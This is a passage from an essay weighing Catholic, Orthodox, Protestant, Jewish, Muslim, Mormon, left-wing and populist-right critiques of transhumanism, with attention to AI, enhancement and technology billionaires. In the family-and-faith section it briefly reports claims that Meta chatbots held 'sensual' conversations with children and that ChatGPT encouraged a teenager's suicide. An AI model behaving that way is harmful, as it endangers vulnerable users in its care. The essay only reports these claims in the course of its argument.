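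*Magnifica Humanitas* (2026), the first encyclical (a formal letter on Catholic teaching) by Leo XIV, is mainly about artificial intelligence. He discusses transhumanism because he thinks it forms the ideological background in some centres of technological power. He objects to the vision behind the technology, not its use. If people come to regard the human being as something to perfect or surpass, he argues, they will more easily accept that some lives are less useful, desirable or worthy, and may then justify "necessary sacrifices" that fall on the most vulnerable. He welcomes technology that relieves suffering, provided that people keep their capacity for relationship and love.

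Leo also believes there is an authentic way to become "more than human", through grace, God's free gift of a share in his own life. Thomas Aquinas said grace was beyond the power of any created nature. The Commission cites Dante, who coined a verb in the *Paradiso* for passing beyond the human.

### From finitude to grace

Together, the two documents contain an argument that runs roughly as follows:

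1. Human beings are finite. They fall ill, grow old, depend on one another and die, and they know it.
2. They also long for something without limits.
3. Compassion, generosity and respect for other people's dignity often grow out of the experience of limits, so limits are more than defects to correct.
4. Each person's dignity is a gift from God that comes before any achievement, so nobody has to become more perfect in order to matter.
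5. Extra years or abilities cannot satisfy the longing, because they leave a person finite, and an infinite distance separates finite nature from the life of God.
6. Only God can satisfy the longing, through grace.
7. People may therefore use technology to relieve suffering, but they are mistaken if they look to it for salvation.

Nobody disputes the first step. Many people do long for the infinite, as the second step claims, but that longing is not evidence that anything will satisfy it, and some people who dread dying only want to postpone death. The Commission lists four responses to finitude: treating it as absolute, escaping into a "fictitious infinity", coming to terms with it, and living with the tension in the hope of receiving fulfilment as a gift. Many non-believers would choose the third. The Commission says little about why they would be wrong, beyond asserting that nobody can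 find fulfilment in a finite condition.

A non-believer can accept much of the third step. People who have been seriously ill often understand illness better, and people who never needed help might find it harder to give. But this doesn't show that every limit is worth keeping, or that people have the right number of them now. Posthumans would still fail, disagree and lose things they loved. Leo makes a bolder claim, writing that eliminating suffering entirely would extinguish love and desire. That is an objection to David Pearce, one of the Declaration's drafters, who wants biotechnology to abolish suffering, but it has little bearing on someone who wants to cure dementia.

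The fourth step relies on God, but its conclusion may hold without him. Harcourt, in *Three cheers for Magnifica Humanitas*, agrees with Leo that human beings have a special dignity but denies that this dignity needs a theological foundation. Following the philosopher Cora Diamond, he points out that people give one another names instead of numbers, treat the dead with solemnity and do not regard one another as food. He considers this sense of one another's importance part of our biological endowment as a species. If he is right, non-believers also have a reason to be wary of changing the species too much, because the changes might weaken people's sense of one another's importance.

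The weakest part of the Catholic case is the move from wanting to improve people to thinking that unimproved people matter less. Parents who teach a child to read do not think less of people who cannot. Leo, however, is making a psychological and political prediction about what a society will find easier to accept. A Religion News Service article applies his criticism to Orchid and Nucleus Genomics, companies that screen embryos for traits influenced by many genes. For anyone who believes that an embryo is a person, parents who use the results to choose which embryos to discard are already ranking lives. Other people would want evidence that the practice leads to worse treatment of those already born.

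Transhumanists can also accept most of the fifth step. Someone who lived for ten thousand years would still be finite, but most of what transhumanists want, such as more years and a better memory, are finite goods that can be worth having even if they do not satisfy every longing. Non-believers cannot accept the sixth step. Without it, the argument is a warning against expecting too much of technology and against contempt for the weak, and a secular transhumanist could agree with both warnings.

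### Does the argument count against medicine?

Leo complains that people now see incapacity, illness and old age mainly as defects to correct, but doctors have always seen them that way. Smallpox gave people many occasions for courage and devoted nursing, and nobody wants it back. If limits deserve protection because compassion grows from them, it is hard to see why hospitals should remove them.

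Neither Leo nor the Commission accepts that conclusion. Leo says it is right to try to alleviate suffering, and the Commission praises prevention campaigns and early diagnosis. They therefore need a way to distinguish good attempts to overcome human limits from bad ones. The Commission asks how far enhancement is permissible and answers that people must balance what is technically possible with what is "humanly sensible", which leaves the question open.

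Leo's distinction depends on the outlook behind an intervention, but patients with different outlooks can take the same drug with the same effects. One might take a drug that slows ageing because she wants to see her grandchildren grow up, and another because he hopes never to die. Leo's other condition, that people keep their capacity for relationship and love, is easier to apply. It would rule out a drug that dulled attachment to other people but allow slower ageing, immunity to infection and probably a better memory. The argument from finitude therefore cannot allow medicine without also allowing much of what transhumanists want.

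The Commission's discussion of disability has the same difficulty. It denies that God directly wills congenital disabilities, but holds that dependence is part of every human life and that a disability can be part of someone's identity and an occasion for good, wisdom and beauty. It does not call treating a disability wrong. Sandberg also defended the right to remain disabled, but he based it on a freedom to reshape one's body, whereas the Commission asks people to accept the body, including its sex, as a gift.

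Some Catholics think the problem is Leo's starting point. An essay in the National Catholic Reporter contrasts him with Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, a French Jesuit and palaeontologist who believed that evolution was moving towards greater consciousness and union with God. It says Leo presupposes a fixed human essence that technology might serve or threaten, while for Teilhard humanity is still evolving, partly through its technology. Jenkins's *Transhumanism and Catholic Social Teaching* (2025) also draws on Teilhard to support openness to technological development, while criticizing transhumanism. The Commission's view is less static than the contrast suggests. It holds that the soul gives human beings a specific form, but that each person must work out an identity within it, which it compares to sewing a tailor-made suit instead of wearing a uniform.

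### Orthodox Christians and theosis

Eastern Orthodox Christians have a highly developed account of becoming more than human, called theosis or deification, in which people come to share in God's life and resemble him by grace. In *Orthodoxy, Magnifica Humanitas, and transhumanism*, Gayle Woloschak, a professor of radiation oncology, finds the same intuition in Leo's encyclical but is less sure that the drive for artificial intelligence has much to do with transhumanism.

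Some people take transhumanism for a modern version of theosis, because theosis resembles a transhumanist programme. In *Godmanhood vs Mangodhood*, Brandon Gallaher, a theologian at the University of Exeter, sets out to refute them. He begins by calling transhumanism Satanic, and says he means it literally. Following early Christian writers such as Ephrem the Syrian, he holds that the knowledge Adam and Eve took in Eden was not evil. God meant them to have it, along with immortality, once they were mature enough, and they sinned by seizing it early and without trusting him. Gallaher thinks transhumanists repeat the mistake by trying to take through technique what people can only receive after a long discipline of prayer, humility and obedience. He believes people reach eternal life through death with Christ, whereas transhumanists hope to avoid death.

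Gallaher's point about maturity has some force for non-believers too. People may well gain powers before they have the character to use them, and the Declaration gives urgent priority to improving human foresight and wisdom. But wisdom and technology can advance together, and Gallaher does not show that any particular treatment for ageing would come too soon.

He is less careful in describing his opponents. He relies heavily on Ray Kurzweil's vision of intelligence spreading through the universe and on the historian Yuval Noah Harari. Harari describes a project of upgrading humans into gods but is not a member of the movement. He also accuses transhumanists of Gnosticism, the ancient belief that the spirit must escape from matter. The Commission makes a similar charge, and the Catholic bioethicist Joseph Meaney repeats it in the National Catholic Bioethics Center's *Bioethical Insights in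 Magnifica Humanitas*. The charge fits some enthusiasts for uploading, but it hardly fits someone who wants to keep a healthy body for two hundred years.

Gallaher denies that Orthodoxy is hostile to science. *For the Health of Body and Soul* explains that Orthodox teaching on medicine includes "synergy", the idea that human effort can cooperate with God's will, for example through drugs and surgery. This makes Gallaher's position harder to defend, because if a surgeon cooperates with God by repairing a heart, it is unclear why a researcher who slows the heart's ageing would be stealing from him. Gallaher could reply that the researcher does nothing wrong unless she mistakes a long life for a divine one, but then he would be objecting, like Leo, to what she hopes for and not to the technology.

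Orthodox practice is also more permissive than Catholic practice in places. The Catholic Church rejects in vitro fertilisation even for married couples. Woloschak reports that many Orthodox bishops give it their blessing but ask couples to implant one embryo at a time, to limit the number left over. The Orthodox Church has not decided that embryos outside the womb are children. Some Orthodox teaching in Greece, though, does not recommend assisted reproduction as the solution to infertility. The Russian Church's Holy Synod adopted a document on gene therapy and genetic diagnostics in July 2026 and sent it to the Bishops' Council for review, according to OrthoChristian's *Russian Synod adopts document on gene therapy and genetic diagnostics* (2026).

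### Protestant, Jewish and Muslim views

Protestants have no central authority, and their theologians disagree. Paul Ramsey, an American Methodist, warned in *Fabricated Man* (1970) that people should not play God before they have learned to be human. Ted Peters, a Lutheran, answered in *Playing God?* (1997) that the phrase is a poor reason to stop genetic research, because creation is unfinished and God has made human beings creative too. Peters still criticizes transhumanists for forgetting sin. He argues that people with greater powers would be just as selfish and better able to act on it. This is a better objection than the charge of playing God, because it does not depend on where nature's boundaries lie.

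One Jewish argument for improving on nature comes from a rabbinic story in which a Roman governor asks Rabbi Akiva whose works are finer, God's or those of human beings. Akiva says those of human beings, and shows him ears of grain beside finished cakes. The story explains circumcision as people completing a body that God left unfinished. Byron Sherwin, a Conservative rabbi, argued in *Golems Among Us* (2004) that the legends of the golem, a creature that scholars bring to life, support a similar openness to biotechnology. Hava Tirosh-Samuelson, a historian of Jewish thought, criticises transhumanism as a secular faith with a misguided idea of perfection. Jewish law is generally more permissive about embryos than Catholic teaching. The Talmud treats an embryo in its first forty days as "mere water", and many rabbis allow married couples to use in vitro fertilisation and to test embryos for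 serious disease.

Muslims often quote a saying of the Prophet Muhammad that God has provided a remedy for every disease except old age. In this saying, ageing is a disease, as transhumanists believe, but it has no cure. In the Qur'an, Satan vows to make people alter God's creation, and jurists cite the verse against changing the body without need. In 1998 the Muslim World League's council of jurists accepted genetic engineering to prevent or treat disease but rejected its use to improve the human race. This rule is clearer than Leo's, though vaccines and ageing remain hard to classify under it. Sunni councils permit in vitro fertilisation between husband and wife, and in 1999 Iran's Ayatollah Ali Khamenei also permitted donated eggs and sperm under certain conditions.

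The Indian philosopher Muhammad Iqbal came closer to transhumanist themes in his lectures, published in 1930 as *The Reconstruction of Religious Thought in Islam*. He described human beings as God's co-workers, who must earn personal immortality by strengthening the self through action. He was not proposing a technology.

### Mormon and Christian transhumanists

Calvin Mercer and Tracy Trothen, who study religion and human enhancement, write for AI and Faith that religion and transhumanism are reinterpreting each other. The Mormon Transhumanist Association is the clearest example. Its members founded it in March 2006 and affiliated it with the World Transhumanist Association four months later. The Transhumanist Declaration is one of the Mormon association's two official statements of position. The association's *Humanity+ and the Transhumanist Declaration* matches each point of the Declaration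 to Mormon teaching. For example, it pairs the hope of overcoming ageing with St Paul's promise that death is the last enemy God will destroy.

Mormon theology suits this purpose unusually well. Joseph Smith, the founder of Mormonism, taught that God was once as humans are now, and that humans can progress to become like him. On that view, human nature is not infinitely distant from God's, and the fifth step of the Catholic argument fails. Orthodox theologians hold that people can share in God's activity but never in his essence, so they become gods by grace and not by nature. Lincoln Cannon, a co-founder of the Mormon Transhumanist Association, replies in its *Most Theologians Misunderstand Theosis* (2024) that they become Gods "by grace AND nature", and blames the opposite view on Plato. Catholics and Orthodox would say that Cannon has a different God in mind, which seems right.

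Cannon has also offered a "New God Argument", which starts from trust that humanity will survive to become "superhumanity". It holds that beings with such power would probably be more compassionate than we are, since otherwise they would have destroyed themselves first. If they also create many worlds like the one in their past, then we probably live in such a world, and a compassionate superhumanity probably made it. The step about creation resembles Bostrom's argument that we may live in a computer simulation. The step about compassion is doubtful, because beings who had learned not to kill one another might still be careless about the worlds they made, and the existence of smallpox in our world is some evidence of such carelessness.

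In December 2025 Pope Leo asked an audience in St Peter's Square whether science could defeat death, and whether it could guarantee that a life without death would be happy (Holy See Press Office, *General Audience, 10.12.2025*, 2025). He said that death is part of life and the passage to eternal life, and that Christians can join St Francis in calling it their sister. Cannon (2026) answered him almost line by line in *Pope Leo Flatters Sister Death*, preferring the Book of Mormon's name for death, an "awful monster". Cannon concedes that science cannot guarantee happiness, which also takes virtue, but points out that Jesus told his disciples to raise the dead and that Paul wrote that some people would become immortal without dying. If faith without works is dead, Cannon argues, people who believe in the resurrection should work for it, and technology is an extension of human works.

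Leo can reply that the disciples raised the dead by God's power, and that those they raised presumably died again. Still, Cannon exposes a tension in Leo's position. Leo himself says that people experience death as a sentence and a contradiction, and Christians have never thought it wrong to delay death. A Christian could agree with him that only grace gives eternal life and still spend a career trying to slow ageing, much as a Christian doctor might spend one treating cancer.

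The Christian Transhumanist Association comes close to that position. It calls on Christians to work against illness, hunger, injustice and death as part of God's renewal of creation. *On the Magnificence of Humanity*, a reply to the encyclical in the association's newsletter, welcomes most of what Leo wrote, including his concern for the least powerful and his warning about "necessary sacrifices". It differs from him in suggesting that Christian humanism, which it dates to the Renaissance, may lack the intellectual tools for a digital age, and that Christian transhumanism has them.

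The reply does not say what these tools are, and it does not defend longer lives or any other enhancement. It says that people become "truly more than human" through the fulfilment of their humanity in faith, hope and love, which Leo would gladly accept. A reader asked why the association did not just say "more fully human", since "more than human" suggests that God's creation of human beings was not enough. Leo uses both phrases, quoting Pope Francis, who wrote that people become fully human when they let God take them beyond themselves. To differ from Leo, Christian transhumanists would have to argue that technology can be one way God does this.

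## The left's case against transhumanism

Pope Leo and the International Theological Commission objected mainly to what transhumanists hope for, while critics on the left are more concerned with who will own the new technologies, who will decide how people use them, and what happens to everyone else in the meantime. Few of them defend a fixed human nature. Rojas-Cortés (2024), reviewing a book by Alexander Thomas of the University of East London, calls objections based on human nature ineffective, because nobody listens to them once a technology works. Thomas gives them "little or no attention".

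### Who owns the technology

Thomas (2024), in *The Politics and Ethics of Transhumanism*, takes three values that More and Vita-More claim for their movement: the continuous questioning of knowledge, plurality and inclusivity. He accepts the values but argues that none of them could survive if companies develop enhancement under present-day capitalism:

1. Companies that profit from predicting and steering behaviour collect data on as much of life as they can. People who depend on these companies for their picture of the world are badly placed to question it.
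2. Competition pushes everyone towards the enhancements that employers and markets reward, so people become more alike.
3. Automation may leave many people with nothing to sell that the owners of the machines want to buy, and the owners will have little reason to include them.

Thomas argues that firms that fail to grow lose out to those that do, so firms favour whatever raises measurable output. He calls this instrumental reason, a Frankfurt School term for thinking that seeks efficient means without examining the ends. For example, a company can make money from a drug that keeps exhausted nurses alert, even if hiring more nurses would be better for both nurses and patients.

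Most of this is an objection to who owns the technology now. Herbert Marcuse, the Frankfurt School philosopher on whom Thomas relies here, thought that technology could serve other values in a different society. In *The Digital Tech Broligarchy's Interest in Left-Wing Science Fiction*, Boucher and McAvan (2026) are just as hostile to the technology billionaires, but they say that life extension and cryonics are not intrinsically immoral. They make an exception only for eugenics.

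Thomas also claims, more strongly, that transhumanists share the capitalist faith that technical progress brings progress in general. He ends by calling transhumanism capitalism's "narcissistic, egomaniacal outgrowth". His own history of the movement counts against this, since Haldane and Bernal were socialists and Fedorov condemned the "pillage and plunder" of nature. Ending private ownership wouldn't guarantee better goals either. Soviet planners, who had no shareholders, dried up most of the Aral Sea to irrigate cotton.

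Left-wing transhumanists mostly agree with Thomas about ownership. Arroyo would make the technology public property, while Hughes would regulate it and pay for it through public insurance. The British writer Aaron Bastani, who is not part of the transhumanist movement, similarly expects automation to create abundance that a popular movement can then bring under common control. Boucher and McAvan call this naive because Bastani ignores how private development has shaped artificial intelligence. Their objection probably holds for software that a company designed to monitor its workers, but it would not hold for a drug that slows ageing, which works the same way whoever owns the patent.

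### The pressure to enhance

Thomas thinks morphological freedom offers little protection from competition, even if it rules out legal compulsion. If most workers accept an enhancement, those who refuse may become unemployable, so, he writes, "We literally have to transcend in order to conform". He quotes Daniel Sarewitz, an American scholar of science policy, who compares enhancement to a crowd in which everyone stands on tiptoe to get a better view.

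Suppose a safe drug lets lawyers work 60 hours a week instead of 50 without tiring. The first lawyers to take it are promoted. Once they all take it, nobody has an advantage, and each of them has lost ten hours of free time a week. The firms and their clients benefit from the extra work.

The comparison fits enhancements that are valuable because they put someone ahead of other people. Immunity to a disease is at least as useful when others have it too. Better memory is a mixed case, because it cannot raise everyone's rank in an exam but could make all doctors better at their jobs. The objection is therefore strong against some enhancements but has almost no force against longer healthy life.

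This objection would also apply under different ownership, since athletes, students and armies compete under any economic system. Sarewitz remarks that the most enhanced people today are probably American soldiers. Free public provision, the technoprogressives' usual remedy for unequal access, could even increase the pressure, since nobody could cite cost as a reason to refuse the lawyers' drug. Democratic regulation of the competition itself is a better answer for technoprogressives. A legal limit on working hours, for example, would remove most of the reason to take the drug.

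Democratic control also raises the question of who decides. In 2008 Savulescu and the philosopher Ingmar Persson argued that a safe and effective way of improving people's morals should be compulsory, because those who most need it are the least likely to want it. Thomas objects that people disagree about what is moral and that, in practice, powerful interests would decide. He counts Savulescu among the transhumanists, though Savulescu does not necessarily accept the label. Compulsion also contradicts morphological freedom. The proposal shows why public ownership would need to come with a right to refuse.

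### Up-wing politics

FM-2030 thought that technology would make the quarrel between left and right obsolete. In his 1973 manifesto, he argued that conservatives, liberals and radicals all accept that people must age, die and compete for scarce goods, and disagree only about how to live within those limits. His "Up-wingers" accept no limit as permanent. He reasoned that if technology abolished scarcity and death, people would have much less to fight over, so the main political task was to develop the technology.

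In a later article, *Up/Down Politics and Techno-Human Relations*, Thomas replies that technology supplies means but cannot determine ends. Calling a change an enhancement means judging that it makes life better, and people disagree about that for political and ethical reasons. He calls FM-2030's position a view from nowhere, because someone with no predicament would have no circumstances.

FM-2030 was partly right, because technology can end some disputes. Vaccination eradicated smallpox, so nobody argues any more about how to quarantine its patients. But new technology also creates conflicts. Before surgeons could transplant kidneys, nobody had to decide who should get one. Even if abundance eventually ended most disputes about distribution, people would still have to settle who benefits first and who bears the burdens in the meantime, which are questions the left and right ordinarily argue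 about.

*The Proactionary Imperative* (2014), by Steve Fuller and Veronika Lipinska, later applied "up" to transhumanists and risk-takers and "down" to environmentalists and advocates of precaution. The political theorist Dan Zimmer, whom Thomas follows, traces both camps to cybernetics, the mid-twentieth-century study of control and communication in animals and machines. In his account, up-wingers learned from it to see living things as information processors and came to prize intelligence, while down-wingers learned to see them as parts of complex systems that nobody fully understands or controls, and came to prize wisdom.

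Thomas sides with the down-wingers, but admits that they have little influence on current politics and that critical posthumanists are better at description than at inspiring mass action. He also thinks they should reject the idea that future politics will divide between up and down, since the choice is not between technical progress and giving up technology. Hughes, who has abandoned his prediction of a third political axis, would agree.

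Thomas's complaint therefore applies to transhumanists who expect technology to replace politics, but not to those who want voters to control technology. He worries most that the first group has helped the authoritarian right, whose members like the idea that clever people with machines could do without voters. The journalist Gil Durán, interviewed in Hendrix (2026), *Gil Durán Maps the Rise of the 'Nerd Reich'*, makes a harsher version of this charge. Durán says a "cult of apocalyptic billionaires" hopes to end democracy using cryptocurrency and artificial intelligence. The Transhumanist Declaration contains no such aim.

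### Future abundance and present conflicts

The left's critics also claim that talk of a transformed future draws attention away from present conflicts. Boucher and McAvan argue that people in the AI industry predict painful disruption soon and abundance for all later. Meanwhile, employers gain from what Marx called relative surplus value. If a machine lets a worker produce the equivalent of her wage in two hours instead of four, her employer keeps what she produces in the two hours saved. Boucher and McAvan expect AI to make mental work cheaper but doubt that it will permanently replace the people who do it. Their complaint would be stronger if it did, since owners would then need hardly any workers.

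They support their doubt with figures from the media theorist Christian Fuchs, who found that the number of employees worldwide rose from 2.3 billion in 1991 to 3.4 billion in 2022, despite automation. World population grew by about the same proportion, so the figures show that earlier automation did not shrink employment overall, but they are weak evidence about machines that can do most mental work.

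On care, Thomas worries about scientists who trace distress to a patient's neurons and so overlook the job or poverty that caused it. He also criticises the transhumanist writer Elise Bohan, who by his account expects machines to take most jobs and recommends better drugs and virtual worlds for people left without work, instead of redistribution or public services. On climate, he cites Fuller and Lipinska, who report that some proactionaries would accept the long-term degradation of the Earth as a serious possibility and focus on settling space. He adds that More denies there is a climate crisis.

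These examples show that some transhumanists neglect present problems, but not that their hopes cause the neglect. A libertarian may oppose public services for reasons unrelated to the future. Thomas comes closer to showing a cause when he discusses large numbers. Bostrom has calculated that every second of delay in settling the surrounding supercluster of galaxies loses about 10²⁹ potential lives. Boucher and McAvan compare another of his figures, 10⁵⁸ possible digital lives, with the roughly 10¹⁰ people on Earth. They conclude that the living count for almost nothing in this comparison, and they call the implications genocidal.

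The arithmetic does not make a living person worth less than a future one. But somebody who simply maximised the expected number of good lives would have to sacrifice everyone now alive if doing so raised the chance of that future by slightly more than one in 10⁴⁸. This is a serious objection to that ethic under any system of ownership. Transhumanists need not hold that ethic, and the Declaration's commitments to individual rights and solidarity count against it.

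Boucher and McAvan find the same bargain in the way technology billionaires read the Scottish novelist Iain M. Banks. His Culture novels describe a civilisation without money or compulsory work, run by benevolent superintelligent machines called Minds. Banks was a socialist who disliked the very rich. But Elon Musk has called himself a "utopian anarchist of the kind best described by Iain Banks", and registered his family office as Excession, the title of one of the novels. Jeff Bezos calls Banks a personal favourite, and Mark Zuckerberg chose *The Player of Games* for his 2015 reading list.

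The Culture has a secret service, Special Circumstances, which deceives and sabotages hostile civilisations for what the Minds consider good ends. Boucher and McAvan think Banks treats it with irony and the billionaires miss this. They argue that reading the novels as a blueprint excuses unemployment and authoritarian rule now for the sake of a benign future that only a few people can foresee.

This reading is ingenious, but the evidence for it is thin, consisting mostly of social media posts, company names and book recommendations. Boucher and McAvan quote no entrepreneur who invokes Special Circumstances to justify a harm. One of their examples, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, counts against their reading, because he admires the Culture for values that he thinks lead towards democracy and the rule of law. Boucher and McAvan themselves say that science fiction has influenced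 these men without determining what they do. A left-wing transhumanist can reply that the billionaires have taken up Banks's ideas about machines but not his socialism, so the criticism applies to them rather than to transhumanism.

An experiment could test whether transhumanist ideas distract people from present harms. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested a similar charge against warnings that AI might destroy humanity. According to DIZH, a Zurich research initiative, they ran three online experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Participants who read dramatic warnings remained just as worried about present harms. But this result may not apply to transhumanist promises of abundance, which may reassure people, whereas warnings may make them more alert in general.

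Repeating the experiment with transhumanist promises would give better evidence. Researchers could show some participants a forecast of long life and plenty, then ask everyone how much they support spending on care, protection for workers and cuts in carbon emissions. The charge would be much stronger if support were lower among those who had read the forecast, and much weaker if it were not, at least as a claim about the public. Hughes already accepts part of the charge. He complains that believers in the Singularity expect poverty and climate change to solve themselves. Technoprogressives answer that people can campaign for longer lives and better public services at once.

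### Escape from everyone else

The American media theorist Douglas Rushkoff makes the charge of escape most vividly in *Survival of the Richest* (2018). He had accepted a large fee to speak at a private resort about the future of technology, and his audience turned out to be five very wealthy men, mostly from hedge funds. They asked whether New Zealand or Alaska would suffer less from climate change, and whether Ray Kurzweil's consciousness would survive a transfer to a computer. One had nearly finished building an underground bunker and asked how he could control his guards after "the event", meaning whatever disaster brought society down. The men considered locks on the food supply, disciplinary collars for the guards, and robots.

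Rushkoff concluded that for such people the future of technology is about escaping climate change, migration, the body, vulnerability and dependence on others. Thomas cites rockets as well as bunkers, and says the old hope of freeing everyone from the human predicament has become a plan for some people to avoid its hardships.

Five anonymous investors are poor evidence about transhumanists, and a bunker is an old survival technology, not a posthuman one. The story shows more clearly that the men could not think of a way to do without other people, and they spent most of the hour on how to make the guards obey. Rushkoff also points out that digital technology depends on miners, on forced labour in some supply chains, and on poor families who pick through toxic waste. The founder of Fairphone, which set out to make an ethical phone, now calls its products only "fairer".

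Rushkoff objects to a few people using technology to escape from everyone else, not to great optimism about how it might benefit society. His objection would not apply to a treatment for ageing that reached everybody. Hughes's objection to offshore longevity clinics rests on the same distinction between private escape and shared benefit.

### The independent individual

Even if the public owned everything, critical posthumanists would still object that transhumanists try to improve the human being when they should question their idea of what a human being is. *Transhumanism as Capitalist Continuity* (2025) describes the human being transhumanists have in mind as an "enhanced, autonomous agent". Critical posthumanists think people exist only through their relations with other people, other species and their surroundings.

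The American literary scholar N. Katherine Hayles attacks the idea that a mind could leave its body. She returned to the argument of her book *How We Became Posthuman* (1999) in Metanexus' *H-: Wrestling with Transhumanism*. The engineer Claude Shannon measured information by probability. A message with a one-in-two chance of being sent carries one bit, and a message with a one-in-eight chance carries three, whatever its meaning or medium. This works well for designing telephone lines, but Hayles argues that writers such as Moravec stretched the idea far beyond its purpose when they treated a person as a pattern that could move from a brain to a computer.

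Russell Blackford, an Australian philosopher, replied in 2008 on the website of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET). He shared Hayles's doubts about uploading but thought she had never justified them. He seems right, because Hayles mostly explains where the idea came from, and an idea with a dubious history may still be true. Many transhumanists also base their hopes on functionalism, which doesn't depend on Shannon's theory. In any case, her objection applies to uploading, not to living longer in a human body.

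Rosi Braidotti makes a broader objection to the humanist ideal of "Man", which she traces from ancient Greece to Leonardo's drawing of a perfectly proportioned male body. She argues that Europeans presented one kind of person as the measure of everyone. Thomas thinks transhumanists keep this habit when they describe enhancement as more intelligence, strength or years of life, as though everyone could be measured on a single scale. Braidotti does not want to discard humanism entirely, because she thinks it inspired great hopes for freedom even though it was complicit in crimes. Feminist critics are not always hostile to technology. Donna Haraway, whose *Cyborg Manifesto* (1985) influenced critical posthumanists, welcomed the blurring of the line between people and machines, provided that people took responsibility for how they drew such lines.

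The feminist point about dependence does the most damage to arguments like Sandberg's. An adult who appears to manage alone has usually relied on years of care from other people, much of it unpaid work by women, and will probably rely on it again. A right not to be interfered with doesn't help people who need care or those who give it. Enhancement also makes it harder to tell whether someone is choosing independently, since a treatment may change what that person wants.

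Hughes conceded much of this in 2010, when he wrote that transhumanists had "yet to grapple" with the erosion of the liberal individual. His support for public care and insurance is a partial answer, since both treat dependence as normal. But neither settles whose wishes should count when a treatment changes what the patient wants.

The critics need some idea of the individual too. Herbrechter warns in *Eleven Takes on Critical Posthumanism* against confusing individuality with individualism, autonomy and personal freedom. Thomas objects to compulsory moral enhancement because it would leave people unable to make their own moral decisions, and he concludes that human rights may be vital protection against what the new technologies make possible. These arguments make a better case for revising the transhumanist idea of autonomy to include the care and security people need in order to choose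 than for abandoning it.

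## The populist right's case against transhumanism

American populists on the right, like critics on the left, accuse technology billionaires of planning to leave everyone else behind, but they talk about transhumanism far more often. The best known is Steve Bannon, who was briefly an adviser in Donald Trump's first White House and now hosts the podcast *War Room*. Its transhumanism editor is Joe Allen, who studied religion and human evolution at Boston University and has worked as a rigger at rock concerts and cage fights, according to Lit Hub's *Joe Allen on Transhumanism and the War Against Humanity*. Bannon's publishing imprint released Allen's book *Dark Aeon* (2023). In Congress, their nearest ally is Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri.

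Fukuyama and Kass would have objected to enhancement even if everyone could afford it and chose it freely. The populists care more about who is behind it. They accuse an elite of wanting to replace ordinary people with the help of technology that undermines family and faith, and they accuse governments of serving the firms that build it.

### The elite and the common man

Hawley made the fullest version of the argument in a speech to the National Conservatism Conference in Washington on 4 September 2025. He began with Gilgamesh, the king in the Mesopotamian epic who finds a plant that restores youth, loses it to a serpent and goes home mortal. He said the "tech barons" have resumed the quest. He did not mind a billionaire spending a fortune trying to live for ever. But he argued that America rests on the worth and liberty of the common man, and that transhumanism is "an elite project by definition",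 because overcoming common limits means replacing common people. He saw no place in a world "where all is silicon" for farmers and construction workers, who make their living with their bodies.

This argument uses "common" in two senses. Old age is common because it can affect anyone, while a farmer is common in the sense of being ordinary. Cataract surgery removes a common weakness without replacing anyone. Hawley's historical evidence is also selective. He quoted Julian Huxley's remark that the universe is becoming conscious of itself "in a few of us human beings" and took "a few" to mean the people who would rule. In the same essay, Huxley wrote that the species could transcend itself "in its entirety, as humanity". But Huxley did advocate eugenics, so Hawley's charge of elitism has some basis.

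Hawley also complained that ordinary people would never get the billionaires' health treatments. Kass had mocked people who made that complaint while calling enhancement dehumanising, since nobody should want a larger share of something harmful. Hawley can answer that he worries less about unequal access than about the "caste system of a new and cruel type" he predicted, in which genetically modified people would govern the rest.

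Hawley's argument about work was stronger. He pointed to 3.5 million truck drivers whom self-driving vehicles could put out of work, and to a chief executive's forecast that half of entry-level white-collar jobs could go within five years. Chronicles' *MAGA's Transhumanist Tension* (2025) cites a fall of about 35 per cent in American entry-level job postings since January 2023, but the post-pandemic hiring boom had left postings high at that point, so AI may explain only part of the fall. None of this depends on transhumanism, because a firm that replaces its drivers to save money will do so whether or not its owners are transhumanists. Hawley almost conceded the point when he said that AI was fulfilling transhumanist goals "whatever its boosters may believe".

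Bannon's language is harsher. In February 2025 he told Billot (2025), a journalist at UnHerd, that Elon Musk wanted to impose "freak experiments" on the country and "play-act as God". Media Matters, a liberal watchdog, transcribed remarks in which he borrowed the name of the Great Replacement, a far-right conspiracy theory that elites are replacing white populations with immigrants. He said the real replacement was of *Homo sapiens* by "human 2.0".

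Allen's account leaves more room for good intentions. He writes of "good people constructing a digital abomination". He defines transhumanism as "the great merger of humankind with the Machine", which he thinks now "consists of billions using smartphones" and will later involve wiring brains to AI. On this definition, transhumanism happens to people whether or not they believe in it, and most of Allen's readers are taking part. The definition is nearly useless for identifying an ideology, but it does describe how a society might drift into a change that nobody voted for, which a definition based on people's aims would leave out.

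### Family and faith

Social conservatives made a case about the family before they made one about transhumanism. In a report from the Institute for Family Studies (2025), they argue that American technology has weakened parents' moral authority, reduced the "procreative potential of spouses" and turned children's data and relationships into commodities. Hawley cited more concrete examples, including internal documents in which Meta allowed its chatbots to have "sensual" conversations with children, and the case of a teenager whom, he said, ChatGPT had encouraged to commit suicide.

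These are serious complaints about products already on sale, but those products don't enhance anyone. Embryo screening is closer to what transhumanists want. In First Things' *A New Fusionism*, a religious conservative condemns the screening company Heliospect because its services destroy embryos and separate sex from reproduction. The objection to separating sex from reproduction applies to all in vitro fertilisation, which many Republican voters use or support.

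Bannon told listeners in February 2021 that transhumanism was "a religion of the technocratic elite" and that, like communism, it would prove to be "the God that failed". Salvo's *The Theocracy of Machines* summarises a *War Room* segment in which Allen saw in Musk and the musician Grimes a new spiritual order that would have humans submit to machines. In these arguments, neither man addresses Mormon and Christian transhumanists, who are evidence that the movement's aims do not require giving up God.

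Hawley drew a political conclusion from the religious objection. He said that people are "creatures, not deities", and that since God alone stands above them, "no man or class of men" should govern the rest. A non-believer can accept this conclusion as a reason to stop anyone from gaining power that nobody can check. That reason applies to a company with a monopoly on advanced AI and to a ruler who never dies, but it is hard to see how it applies to a retired farmer who takes a drug to slow ageing.

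### Governments and firms

Bannon was making the third charge before Trump's second term. In 2021 he said that Trump's voters were unknowingly "financing" transhumanist research, and he later described the Biden administration's cancer initiative as a covert operation. Since Trump returned to office with technology billionaires among his backers, populists have made the charge against their own side.

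The conservative magazine Chronicles concludes that Vice President JD Vance belongs to "the transhumanist camp". It reports that the investor Peter Thiel gave at least $10 million to Vance's Senate campaign, and that Palantir, the data company Thiel co-founded, has won at least $300 million in new federal business since the 2024 election. It also cites a Washington club with a $500,000 membership fee, opened by Vance's allies, and Vance's impatience with "hand-wringing about safety".

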